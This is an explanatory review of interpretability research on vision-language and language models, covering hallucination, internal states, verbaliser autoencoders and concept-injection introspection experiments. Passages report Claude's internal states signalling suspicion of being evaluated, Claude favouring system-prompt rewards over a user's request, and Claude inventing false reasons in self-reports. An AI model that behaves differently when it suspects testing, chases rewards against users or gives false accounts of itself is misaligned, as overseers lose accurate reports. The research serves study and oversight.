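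It makes sense to rule out mismeasurement first, because the other explanations assume that the readout matches the state. But researchers can't do that without some idea of what the state does in the network. To decide whether the autoencoder or the model confuses raccoons with cats, they would have to find out whether the model's later layers treat a raccoon as a cat. The same applies when a lens outputs the name of an object that isn't in the picture.

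### Concepts in pure noise

Suresh and colleagues ran an experiment in which the images could not be the source of the concepts. They generated 1.3 million images of random noise and passed them through the vision encoder of a 12-layer CLIP model. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations, none of which came from photographs. Each autoencoder represented a state of 768 numbers using features from a set of 49,152.

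They then used 50,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection to find out what the features stood for. For each feature in a random sample, they took the 16 photographs that activated it most and measured how similar the photographs' labels were in meaning. They counted a feature as interpretable if the average similarity was above 0.75, on a scale from −1 to 1. Many features passed, and each seemed to correspond to a recognisable kind of thing.

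Suresh and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the encoder's results. They added a feature's direction to the states for 32 unrelated photographs, at a strength chosen by trying a range of values. The feature passed only if CLIP's best label for all 32 became the feature's own label. Fewer features passed this test, mostly in the early and middle layers. They conclude that these networks impose meaningful structure on inputs that have none, and connect this with hallucination, in which a model produces plausible content that its input does not support.

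Alternatively, the autoencoder may have supplied much of the structure. It has to describe whatever states it receives as a combination of a few features, and it will find some set of directions that does this even if the states mean nothing. The names also came entirely from photographs. CLIP's training organised its states by what pictures show, so many directions, even random ones, might pick out similar photographs. The researchers could test this by scoring random directions the same way, or by repeating the experiment on a network with random weights, but their main text reports neither comparison. The threshold of 0.75 is also less demanding if the labels of unrelated photographs already score high for similarity on the same measure.

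Suresh and colleagues trained a second set of autoencoders with different random starting points and settings. The two sets shared 35% of their features in the first three layers, 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in the deeper layers. The researchers interpret the shared features as a robust core. These features would be hard to dismiss as accidents of one autoencoder, but most features depended on which autoencoder the researchers trained.

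The steering test is the best evidence that the error is not purely an artefact of the tool. If adding a direction reliably makes CLIP label unrelated photographs as, say, dogs, then the later layers process that direction as dog-related, whatever tool found it. But the test used photographs and added the direction at a deliberately high strength, so it does not show that the same feature's weaker activity in a noise image affects what CLIP does with that image.

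In a second experiment, Suresh and colleagues trained autoencoders on ordinary photographs, then cut photographs into pieces and shuffled the pieces. With the smallest pieces, 28 pixels across, an average of 38 more features were active at layer 6 than for intact photographs. They take this as a sign that the model searches more widely for concepts when its input is confusing. But an autoencoder trained on intact photographs may simply need more features to approximate states unlike any in its training.

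In their work on text, they used the features active while the language model Gemma 2B read an article to partly predict how unfaithful its summary would be, explaining about 27% of the variation. Among the quarter of summaries with the most hallucination, suppressing ten features at one layer reduced the average hallucination score from 0.91 to 0.72. So some of the features that autoencoders find do contribute to a model's mistakes. But these results come from a language model reading real articles, and they don't show that CLIP misrepresents noise.

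The noise experiment supports at most the claim that CLIP's states for noise vary partly along directions that the network also uses to distinguish real things. This is a fact about the model, but it does not show that CLIP mistakes noise for a dog. If a "dog" feature had the function of being active only for dogs, its activity for noise would be an error, even if CLIP had never encountered noise in training. To show that the model makes this error, researchers would need to compare the feature's activity for a noise image with its activity for photographs of dogs. They could then remove the feature from the state for the noise image and check whether CLIP matched that image less closely with the caption "a dog".

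## What happens when a model's answer contradicts its internal states

An image of pure noise depicts nothing, so a model can't be right about what it shows. If a photograph shows a dog, we can compare both the model's internal states and its answer with the dog. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) defines hallucination in vision-language models as a mismatch between the text they generate and the image or instruction they were given. This definition covers only the text. The model's internal states may not contain the same mistake, and in several recent experiments they apparently didn't.

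### A lamp that was not there

In July 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, described a simple case. Its author showed LLaVA-1.5-7B 39 photographs without a lamp and asked, "Is there a lamp in this image?" The model said yes all 39 times. The author then applied the Jacobian lens, which scores words by how strongly a state tends to promote them, to the image positions, and noted where the names of objects ranked among the 32,000 entries in the vocabulary. A plain logit lens gave the same order:

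| Object | Median rank, Jacobian lens | Rank, logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| In the picture | 16 | about 11 |
| Absent, but named in the question | 111 | 282 |
| Absent and not named | 430 | 3,142 |

The author also asked the model to choose, as in "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?", and asked each question with the options in both orders. The model gave exactly the right word in 75 of 78 trials, or 77 if "Dalmatian" counts as correct for "dog". The one real error was calling a phone a car.

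In these tests the question came before the picture, so attention could carry the word "lamp" into the image positions. This probably explains why the lamp ranked higher when the question named it. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in another model. For night-time pictures of highways, the image states separated the parts of the scene better when a correct description came first, scoring 68.2 instead of 63.4 without one. A wrong description lowered the score to 62.1. The image states in the lamp study therefore depended partly on the question.

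A low rank for "lamp", like an inactive feature, does not necessarily represent the lamp's absence. The model can choose between a lamp and a dog just by detecting the dog, but to answer "no" it has to treat weak evidence of a lamp as a sign that there is none. The image states therefore did not support the answer "yes", but they did not strictly contradict it either.

### A Dalmatian becomes a spotted cat

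The author then edited the states by swapping pairs of words, such as "dog" and "cat", as Gurnee and colleagues did with "spider" and "ant". As the strength of the edit increased, the model's preference moved smoothly towards the substitute. The two words tied at strength 1, which is an exact swap, and the preference flipped between about 1.25 and 1.5. Swapping two words unrelated to the picture had no effect at the same strength.

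Before the edit, the model described one photograph as "A Dalmatian dog is standing on a grassy field." After the edit, it described a "cat with black and white spots standing on grass". Replacing "car" with "plane" made the model describe a sky that the photograph didn't show, and it still mentioned a white car in front of the plane. When a dog and a cup stood side by side, the author could edit the dog without affecting the cup.

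After the edit to the Dalmatian, the model's states and its answer agreed, but both were wrong about the animal. The error came from the states, though they were only partly inaccurate, since they still represented something spotted on grass. The edit had to go beyond an exact exchange, which suggests that other information about the dog remained.

These edits show that the model uses its image states when it describes a picture, but not that it uses them when asked whether there is a lamp. The study, a forum post, is also small, covering one model and 39 photographs from 13 categories of object.

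### Why the model said yes

LLaVA also said yes all 39 times when the object in the question was there. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study judgements, separates how well a judge can tell two cases apart (sensitivity, *d*′) from how readily the judge gives one of the answers (the criterion, *c*). *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies it to models that have to say whether two photographs show the same animal:

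*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is how often the model answers yes when yes is right, *F* is how often it answers yes when yes is wrong, and *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A small correction avoids infinite values when a model always gives the same answer. With this correction, both rates in the lamp study are 39.5/40, so *d*′ is 0 and *c* is about −2.2, an extreme bias toward yes.

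*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model may hallucinate either because it lacks the information or because its criterion is too liberal. The forced choices suggest that LLaVA had the information, but a shifted criterion may not be the whole explanation. The author measured how strongly the model leaned towards yes at each layer, at the position where it chooses its next word. The leaning began to grow around layer 13, peaked around layer 20 and stayed positive. The curves for present and absent objects were almost identical. The author concludes that the bias towards yes overwhelmed the visual evidence. But if the evidence had merely been too weak to overcome the bias, the two curves should have differed, with both still favouring yes. Since they nearly coincide, little of the evidence seems to have reached the decision.

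These leanings are internal states too, so some of LLaVA's internal states may have been wrong along with its answer. If the leaning represents that there is a lamp, it is inaccurate, even though other states represent the same photograph accurately. If it only represents "yes" as a likely next word, it may well be correct. To find out, researchers could copy the state into a run where the model has to describe the picture. If the state represents a lamp, the description should tend to mention one.

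Models can favour one answer in different ways. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) reports that models tend to say a visual illusion is present even when someone has altered the picture to remove it, and suggests that the training data contained too many positive cases. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) looks for the cause in how models distribute attention. Much stronger models are also biased. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Fable 5 recognised every AI-generated portrait but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated, while GPT-5.6 was biased towards calling portraits real.

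Some errors cannot come from the criterion, that is, from a general bias towards one answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked text-only language models whether people or AI had written various German texts. Linear probes of the models' internal states separated the two kinds well, but the models often leaned more towards answering "AI" for texts by people than for texts by AI. A general bias would affect all texts alike, so it could not reverse their order. The models must have used the wrong cues, or used good cues the wrong way round.

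### Blue bananas

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) gave ten models of 7 to 72 billion parameters 493 pictures that conflicted with what models have learned about the world. The pictures showed objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. At the last layer, the colour in the picture beat the usual colour in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

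To find out what happened in the remaining cases, the researchers compared each model's states for the blue banana with its states for a yellow one. If a model had answered "yellow" because it failed to register the blue, the two should have been closer together in those cases. But the average distance between them when a model answered correctly was 0.81 to 1.20 times the distance when it did not, and for six of the ten models the difference was no greater than chance could explain. Linear probes could detect the colour a tenth of the way through each network, and their confidence was about the same whichever answer the model gave. One exception was LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model in the lamp study, whose states registered the unusual colour less strongly when it gave the usual one, though this happened for only 33 pictures.

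Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also found that the gap between the last layer's scores for "blue" and "yellow" predicted which of seven models did best, with a rank correlation of 0.85, while the strength of encoding did not. This correlation is less informative than the similar encoding in right and wrong answers, because the last layer's scores more or less are the answer.

They then ran the models on the blue banana while inserting states from the yellow one. This changed between 60% and 84% of the answers from the picture's colour to the usual colour. For most of the models, replacing only the states at the image positions changed nearly as many answers, and replacing only those at the text positions changed almost none. The models therefore rely on their image states when they answer correctly. But this intervention removes the blue from the states, so it cannot show why a model with blue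 in its states answers "yellow".

In a further experiment, the researchers tried to correct the errors more directly by strengthening the direction that separates altered pictures from ordinary ones. For InternVL2, this corrected 16 of about 48 errors but made 6 correct answers wrong. The largest gain for any model was 3.8 percentage points. The method may have been too crude, or correcting many of the errors may take more than a stronger visual signal.

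Models can also make the opposite mistake, answering from the picture when the question is about what is generally true. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), the source of the altered pictures, showed models a strawberry in the wrong colour and asked what colour most strawberries are. The models often gave the colour in the picture. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) traced similar errors to particular attention heads, the units that carry information between positions. These heads focused on whatever was out of place, such as oranges on an operating table. The image states may be accurate in such cases, and the answer is wrong because the model relied on them.

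### How much information goes unused

*Encoded but Unused* estimates how many errors occur despite good visual evidence in the model's internal states. LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL answered questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in ordinary photographs. Probes tested whether the model's states encoded the object's location, and whether the correct word, such as "red", ranked above the alternatives in the object's region. Both kinds of evidence were present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

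Since the probes can be mistaken, the paper also derives a lower bound. Let μ be the share of errors in which the evidence is really there. The probes should usually find nothing in the other errors, so

P(nothing found) ≥ (1 − μ) × P(nothing found, given no evidence)

To estimate the last term cautiously, the researchers added noise to the object and counted how often the probes then found nothing. Some evidence survives the noise, so they assume that the probes find nothing at most as often as they would if the evidence were truly missing. It follows that

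μ ≥ 1 − P(nothing found) / P(nothing found after adding noise)

This gives at least 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

The researchers gave the probes the object's location, whereas the model had to find it. Some evidence may have gone unused because the model attended to the wrong region, as when models confuse neighbouring cars in a row. Increasing attention to the right region corrected 25.2% of the errors with evidence and 12% of those without. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, but about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) also found that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends almost equally to real and imagined objects, so attention alone doesn't separate them.

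In one test by Liu and colleagues, LLaVA-OneVision had to say which of two pictures shared the style of a third. It chose correctly in 53.8% of cases. The researchers also compared the model's internal states for the pictures directly, and chose the picture whose states were more similar to those for the third. This was right in 81.1% of cases. The comparison succeeded where the model failed in 33.3% of cases, and the reverse happened in 6.0%. Luck cannot explain this result, because random guesses would have succeeded where the model failed in only about 23% of cases, and failed where the model succeeded in about 27%.

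Still, the researchers themselves compared the states. Each picture's states carried information about its style, but they need not have represented that the second picture was the better match. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) illustrates the same difference. On its hardest puzzles, probes identified items that belonged to the solution fairly well, scoring 0.69 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. They were much worse at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, scoring 0.52 to 0.61. A model can have the parts of an answer without any state that combines them, in which case no single state contradicts its answer.

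### Information lost on the way

In other cases, the model seems to lose the information before it can use it. LLaVA-OneVision's developers continued to train its vision encoder, SigLIP, along with the rest of the model. Liu and colleagues found that the original SigLIP did better than the retrained version on all six of their visual tasks. On one task, outlining objects, the original scored 59.1, while the output of the retrained encoder and connector scored 51.1. The language model's layers raised that score to 54.6.

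The connecting network can also distort information. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared each picture's nearest neighbours, the pictures with the most similar vectors, before and after this step. In LLaVA, roughly half of the neighbours changed, and the new vectors were worse at finding other pictures of the same species of bird. The researchers also trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connecting network's output. When LLaVA misread a number in a photograph as 18, the reconstruction was poor at several of the patches that mattered for the answer. But a change of neighbours doesn't always mean a loss, since nearly all of them changed in Qwen2.5-VL and its new vectors were better at finding pictures of the same species.

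Models are especially prone to errors on small details. In the 2025 version of *Do You See Me*, a benchmark of visual perception, Kanade and Ganu asked models to match shapes with slight distortions. Accuracy fell sharply as the shapes shrank towards the size of one patch. Kanade and Ganu attribute the drop to the encoder, though accuracy alone cannot show which part of a model failed.

Losing information also differs from misrepresenting something. A state that fits 16 and 18 equally well is not false, but one that favours 18 when the number is 16 is inaccurate. The probes in *Encoded but Unused* don't distinguish the two. If the object is red, a state that strongly indicates green and a state that indicates no colour both count as lacking evidence for red. The errors without evidence for the correct answer, at most 22.5% of LLaVA's errors, therefore include an unknown number of misrepresentations.

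### Right answers with perceptual errors

A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model saw the picture correctly either. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2026) gave several models 150 puzzles from IQ tests and read the reasoning that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote before each answer. Claude solved about 41% of the puzzles. It misdescribed something in the picture in 29% of those correct responses (about 18), and only 54.8% of them contained no error of any kind.

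A person or model that miscounts the triangles in a puzzle may still choose the right option, because the mistake doesn't matter or because a second mistake cancels it. But Kanade and Ganu examined written reasoning, not internal states. The model's image states may have been accurate even though it wrote the wrong number of triangles, just as LLaVA's image states gave little evidence of a lamp when it answered that there was one, or they may have been wrong too. A probe for the number of triangles, trained on other puzzles, could help determine whether the image states were accurate.

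Researchers usually look for misrepresentation by starting from a model's wrong answers. If an inaccurate state happens to lead to the right option, researchers who study only mistakes will miss it and underestimate how often image states are inaccurate.

### Declined, outweighed or never consulted

Perhaps later layers can reject what an image state presents, so that a model registers the banana's blue color but doesn't accept that the banana is blue. The image state would then have something like the face value Travis requires, which a perceiver can accept or reject.

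A simpler possibility is that the model adds up influences and the largest total wins. For the lamp question, we could write

score for "yes" − score for "no" = *b* + *w* × *s*

where *s* is the strength of the evidence for a lamp in the image states, *w* is how much this evidence counts, and *b* is the push towards yes from everything else. If *b* is large enough, the answer is yes even when *s* is low. Nothing has rejected the evidence, any more than a heavy weight on one side of a balance rejects a lighter weight on the other. If *w* is close to zero, the evidence was never consulted.

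The lamp study fits this last description best, because the leaning towards yes hardly depended on whether the object was there. For the blue bananas, *w* cannot be zero, since the models usually reported the colour in the picture. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, provide support for the idea that the visual evidence was outweighed. They showed six models recoloured objects, such as a purple banana, and asked for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object" inside a box. Using "banana" lowered the probability of the colour in the picture by 0.04 to 0.09. The picture was the same in both cases, so the word itself seems to have had a modest effect.

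In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) come closer to a case of a model declining to accept a source. They paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked four models to report one or the other. Probes could recover the objects in both the picture and the caption, and could detect that they disagreed. A model would need to register such a conflict to decline a source. In one model, they also found attention heads that promoted whichever source the question asked about. But reporting a caption's content when asked doesn't involve rejecting the picture.

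Removing a mechanism can change a model's answer without showing how the mechanism produced it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) used prompts that led models to name either an object's colour in a picture or its usual colour. Switching off a few attention heads changed 68% to 96% of the answers based on general knowledge, but at most 7.5% of those based on the picture. The heads might have been blocking the visual evidence or just adding a strong push towards the usual colour.

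An abrupt change in a model's answer also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has accepted one source and rejected another. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) gradually degraded pictures that conflicted with a text, and the model Qwen3 switched sharply from following the picture to following the text. The model outputs the word with the highest score, so a gradual change in the scores can produce a sudden change in the answer.

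Xie and Alanwar avoided this problem by asking models for a number. A picture showed a marker on a ruler, and a sentence gave a slightly different position as a range. A model that weighs the two should give an answer in between. On average the models did, and they relied more on the more precise source, though less consistently than an ideal observer would. But between 39% and 78% of their answers exactly matched the midpoint of the range in the sentence. Much of the apparent weighing therefore came from averaging trials where the model copied the text with trials where it read the picture. This is the best evidence so far that models sometimes answer from one source alone, although copying one source doesn't require any judgement about the other.

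### An experiment to separate them

A simple first test would be to subtract a constant from LLaVA's score for "yes". If the bias had outweighed the evidence, some constant would make most answers right, both for pictures with a lamp and for those without. If the model's answers didn't depend on the evidence, subtracting a constant would only turn a model that always answers yes into one that always answers no.

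To test whether a model can decline to rely on its evidence, researchers should change only its reason to trust a picture. Most conflict experiments blur the picture, which weakens the evidence itself, so they cannot show whether the model trusts the same evidence less. Researchers could instead put the picture first, which keeps the image states identical, tell the model in one version that the photograph shows the user's living room and in the other that it shows someone else's, and ask in both whether there is a lamp in the user's living room.

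They would also need to vary *s* by adding different amounts of the "lamp" direction to the image states, and measure the difference between the scores for yes and no. If the model treats the photograph of the wrong room as irrelevant, *w* should fall towards zero, so that extra evidence of a lamp makes little difference. *w* should stay high when the question is about what the photograph shows. If the added sentence only creates a bias, *b* should change and *w* should stay the same.

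A statement about how common lamps are is a useful control because it should affect only *b*. Laubrock did something similar with text, telling models what share of the texts AI had written. An ideal judge would shift by exactly the change in the prior odds. The base models shifted less than that, and most of the models with further training shifted more.

If *w* does drop for the wrong room, researchers could find which states at the text positions cause the drop and look for the same pattern in ordinary hallucinations. Suppose a model calls a blue banana yellow, and replacing that pattern with the one from a trusted photograph restores both the answer "blue" and the influence of the image states. The model would then have been discounting accurate visual evidence. If the replacement changes only *b*, the evidence was merely outweighed.

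A control system that ignores a sensor after an error signal would also pass this test, and few people would say that it declines to believe the sensor. The case would be stronger if the model discounted a picture for many different reasons, including some that were absent from its training, such as a remark that the photographer had hung a mirror behind the lamp. The model should also rely on the picture again once the user withdraws the remark.

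## Whether putting an internal state into words makes it a report

If a model answers "A cow" when shown the horse, its answer is about the picture. Researchers often want a sentence about the model instead, such as "The states over the animal represent a cow", which can be true even though the picture shows a horse. They can put a state into words by using a tool that assigns words to it, training another model to describe it, or asking the model itself. The results are closer to testimony than an encoder's vectors are, because they include language. The main experiments used text rather than photographs, but they raise the same question of who, if anyone, is claiming what.

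### Words that a lens assigns

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model read a face drawn with keyboard characters. They concluded from the top words that Claude had recognised a face. The lens gives only a ranked list of words, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates these concepts. The statement that Claude recognised a face is therefore the researchers' own, and it describes the model. It would be false if Claude had taken the drawing for random punctuation, even if the drawing clearly looked like a face.

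The lens may produce a word for something that the model does not take to be there. In another experiment, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" at several layers, and "imagine" and "thinking" appeared at others. "Orange" would be wrong as a description of the sentence, but Claude's state was not a mistake about the sentence, because Claude was following an instruction to think about fruit.

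The lens can also give words that the model never asserts. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the beginning of its answer, committing it to the option it had liked less. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" scored high under the lens, yet in 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for that option. If "BUT" was a sign of an objection, Claude did not state the objection in those cases, and so did not report it.

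### A model trained to describe another's states

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that produces whole sentences. They make two further copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a state and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the state. If *h* is the original state, *V*(*h*) the description and *R*(*V*(*h*)) the recovered state, training reduces the average of

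‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

The researchers measure success as the share of the variation among states that the two copies recover. Always guessing the average state would score 0, and perfect recovery would score 1. Their trained versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training does not reward a description for being true or even readable. Without preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received a state as input. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages of text and asked it what a language model reading them must be thinking about. They then trained the verbaliser to produce Opus's summaries from the corresponding states. Opus had access to the passages but not the states, so the verbaliser first learned to describe states from Opus's guesses about what a model would be thinking.

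When the researchers skipped this step, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved. When they included it, the descriptions stayed readable, and paraphrasing them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on what the descriptions ordinarily mean rather than on a private code.

The descriptions also capture something the model uses. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of Claude's state between the lines already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the results to Claude's state. The edit succeeded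 about half the time, with endings such as "a ferocious mouse".

That edit may simply have promoted the word "mouse". A second experiment is harder to explain this way, because its edit did not name the numbers Claude should give. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of Claude's internal state, and adding the resulting difference to the state, made odd answers much more common.

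### Whether the describing model invents what it describes

Verbalisers' descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was processing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a description that wrongly placed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" in the text. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, the error rate was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Statements about a passage's theme were right more often than statements about its details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore advises reading the descriptions for themes and checking findings by other methods.

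But a false statement about the text could still be a true description of the state. If Claude had somehow represented the text as mentioning a white jacket, the verbaliser would have described Claude's state correctly even though the text mentioned no such jacket. The researchers found some evidence that the verbaliser usually introduces the error. Deleting a true statement from a description worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one, as we would expect if false statements corresponded to little in the state. However, the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases, and deleting false statements related to the text worsened reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false ones.

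Statements about what the model thinks are harder to check. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer more than the state contains. Suppose a state indicates only that Claude is reading an exam-style question. The verbaliser might infer that the question is probably from a test and write that Claude suspects a test. It would have invented the suspicion, even if the question did come from a test.

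Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined this by looking at how often the verbaliser's descriptions of Claude's internal states mentioned an evaluation. According to Anthropic, such mentions appeared for 26% of problems from a well-known coding test, but for less than 1% of real conversations. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic tended to make the mentions rarer. A verbaliser whose descriptions depended only on how test-like the text was would show the same pattern. The researchers also added a direction associated with being tested to Claude's states, or subtracted it, and the mentions rose or fell as expected. This is better evidence because the test questions stayed the same, but it mainly shows that the verbaliser can detect a direction when researchers put it there.

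Other researchers train models to answer specific questions about a state, but the wording of a question may suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such models, rewording a question shifted the models' scores by about 10%. A verbaliser at least gets no hint about what the researcher hopes to find.

Anthropic describes the method as training Claude to explain its own activations, but the verbaliser that writes the descriptions is a separate copy with altered weights. The original model takes no part in writing them, so it hasn't reported anything. The verbaliser's sentences are still about the original model's state, and they are false if they misdescribe it. A researcher who publishes one as a finding makes the claim and can be held responsible for it.

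### Asking the model about its own state

In some experiments, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude itself to think of something and then name it. In one example, where it had to think of a sport, "Soccer" scored high under the lens just before the answer, and Claude's answer was "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions at every position, the answer changed to "Rugby".

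The researchers then tested which part of a state such answers depend on. One part, which they call the J-space, can be built from a small number of the lens's word directions. For a typical concept, it accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the pattern that represented the concept. Swapping the J-space alone brought the new word into Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping everything else did so in 5%. Swapping the rest had no effect when they also kept it from influencing the J-space. A model's answer about its state may therefore be accurate and still leave out most of what the state contains.

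An answer may also match some internal states but not others. After the swap from "Spanish" to "French", Claude still continued the passage in Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. But when they asked which language the passage was in, it answered "French". This answer was wrong about the passage and matched only the states that Claude's explicit answers relied on.

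Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space holds what Claude can report and reason with flexibly, much as a "global workspace" does in one theory of human consciousness. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and they think the lens gives an incomplete picture of what a model could report. When they suppressed the J-space, Claude described its own experience in flatter, more mechanical language. Its language changed in the same way when it described an imagined person waiting by the phone for bad news, so the result doesn't particularly support what Claude says about itself.

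### Injected concepts

A model might say "Rugby" only because something makes it likely to produce that word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) discusses a model whose neurons researchers stimulate so that it tends to say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about" and then adds "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence is accurate, but the model had not recognised anything about its state before producing the word.

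Lindsey therefore sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate. The description must also depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The model must not simply infer the state from its own earlier output. Finally, it must represent internally that it is in that state, and not just turn the state directly into words. Lindsey says the experiments provide only indirect evidence for this last condition.

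Lindsey obtained a pattern for a concept by recording a model's state after the request "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average state for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half the trials. Lindsey added a pattern to the model's states in some trials and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before it named the concept.

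Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released models never claimed to detect one. If half of all trials contain an injection, a "yes" from such a model is very good evidence of one, but a "no" is right only about 56% of the time (1 / 1.8). Lindsey also cautions that the models may invent details in their answers, as when Claude called an injected thought "overly intense".

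In another test, Lindsey injected a concept such as "bread" while models read an unrelated sentence. The models could often name the injected word and copy the sentence correctly. So a model can have a state for bread at the token positions of a sentence without treating bread as part of that sentence. This is some evidence that it can distinguish such a state from the text it is reading, though different attention heads may simply retrieve the two kinds of information.

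Lindsey also inserted "bread" as Claude's answer where the word made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally answered that it was an accident. When he also added the pattern for bread to Claude's internal states before the inserted word, Claude more often answered that it had meant to say the word, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. This answer was false, because Lindsey had written the word, but it did depend on Claude's earlier states. A self-report can therefore meet the condition of dependence and still be false about what happened.

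### Detecting a change without knowing what changed

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model produced a claim of detection when there was no injection. At the best layers, 53.9% of Qwen's coherent answers and 31.7% of Llama's contained such a claim, but at most 13.9% and 12.9% named the right concept. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time.

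If the models had partly recognised the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it still claimed a detection about as often, but it named the right concept much less often if the injection was at the later layers. At those layers, correct naming seems to come largely from the injected pattern pushing the model towards the word as it writes.

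Lederman and Mahowald had at first drawn a stronger conclusion about how the detection works. A model might infer that something had happened from evidence anyone could use, such as an odd word in its own text, or it might have direct access to its states, which an outside observer reading the same text would lack. To distinguish these possibilities, they injected concepts into a model and asked it whether someone had injected a thought into *another* model. For injections at many layers, it answered yes as often as when asked about itself, although it had no information about the other model. For injections at some early layers, it answered yes much more often about itself, which they took as evidence of direct access.

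However, the prompt about the other model was longer. When Lederman and Mahowald wrote an equally long prompt about the model itself, the detection rate at the early layers fell in the same way. With a short prompt about another model, the rate was higher than with the long one, though often still significantly below the rate for the model itself. The remaining gap is consistent with direct access, but they have lost confidence in that interpretation because the results depend so much on wording.

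A simple inference from visible text doesn't explain the results either. One version of the experiment replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the name of a concept, such as "Bread". Without an injection, the models still never claimed to detect one, despite the odd word in their own text.

### Whether injection just makes "yes" more likely

*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post, offers a more deflationary explanation. Its author tested 14 open models from five families and compared how much an injection raised the score for "yes", relative to "no", on two kinds of question:

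introspection score = shift when asked about an injected thought − shift when asked a factual question

The factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, had obvious negative answers. The average introspection score was 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to 0.163. Injections also pushed some answers towards "no" when the correct answer was "yes". The author suggests that an injection mostly makes a model less certain of what it would have said, and that the active pattern then supplies the name of the concept.

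Lindsey had asked unrelated questions to check whether injections made "yes" answers more common in general, and they did not. The author replies that counting answers can miss a shift. If "no" starts out much more likely than "yes", an injection may greatly narrow the gap without changing the answer.

Lederman and Mahowald also found little general bias towards "yes" but a considerable bias in prompts that resembled the injection experiment. With injections at one layer and strength, Qwen answered affirmatively 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its rate of detecting real injections at the same layers, so the bias probably explains only part of the effect there.

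Scores in the post varied widely between models. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Qwen-32B scored −2.83, so the near-zero mean does not show that every model lacks the ability. Combining results from many layers could also hide an effect like Lindsey's, which peaked at one layer in Claude Opus 4.1.

In its most informative test, the author asked models about one concept, such as oceans, while injecting either that concept or a very different one, such as masquerades. Whether the two concepts matched made no significant difference in any of the 14 models. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding, since a model that detects only that something is unusual would answer yes in both cases. The studies of open models therefore reach different conclusions about whether the models really detect injections, but they all find that a model's claim to detect one depends little on which concept was injected.

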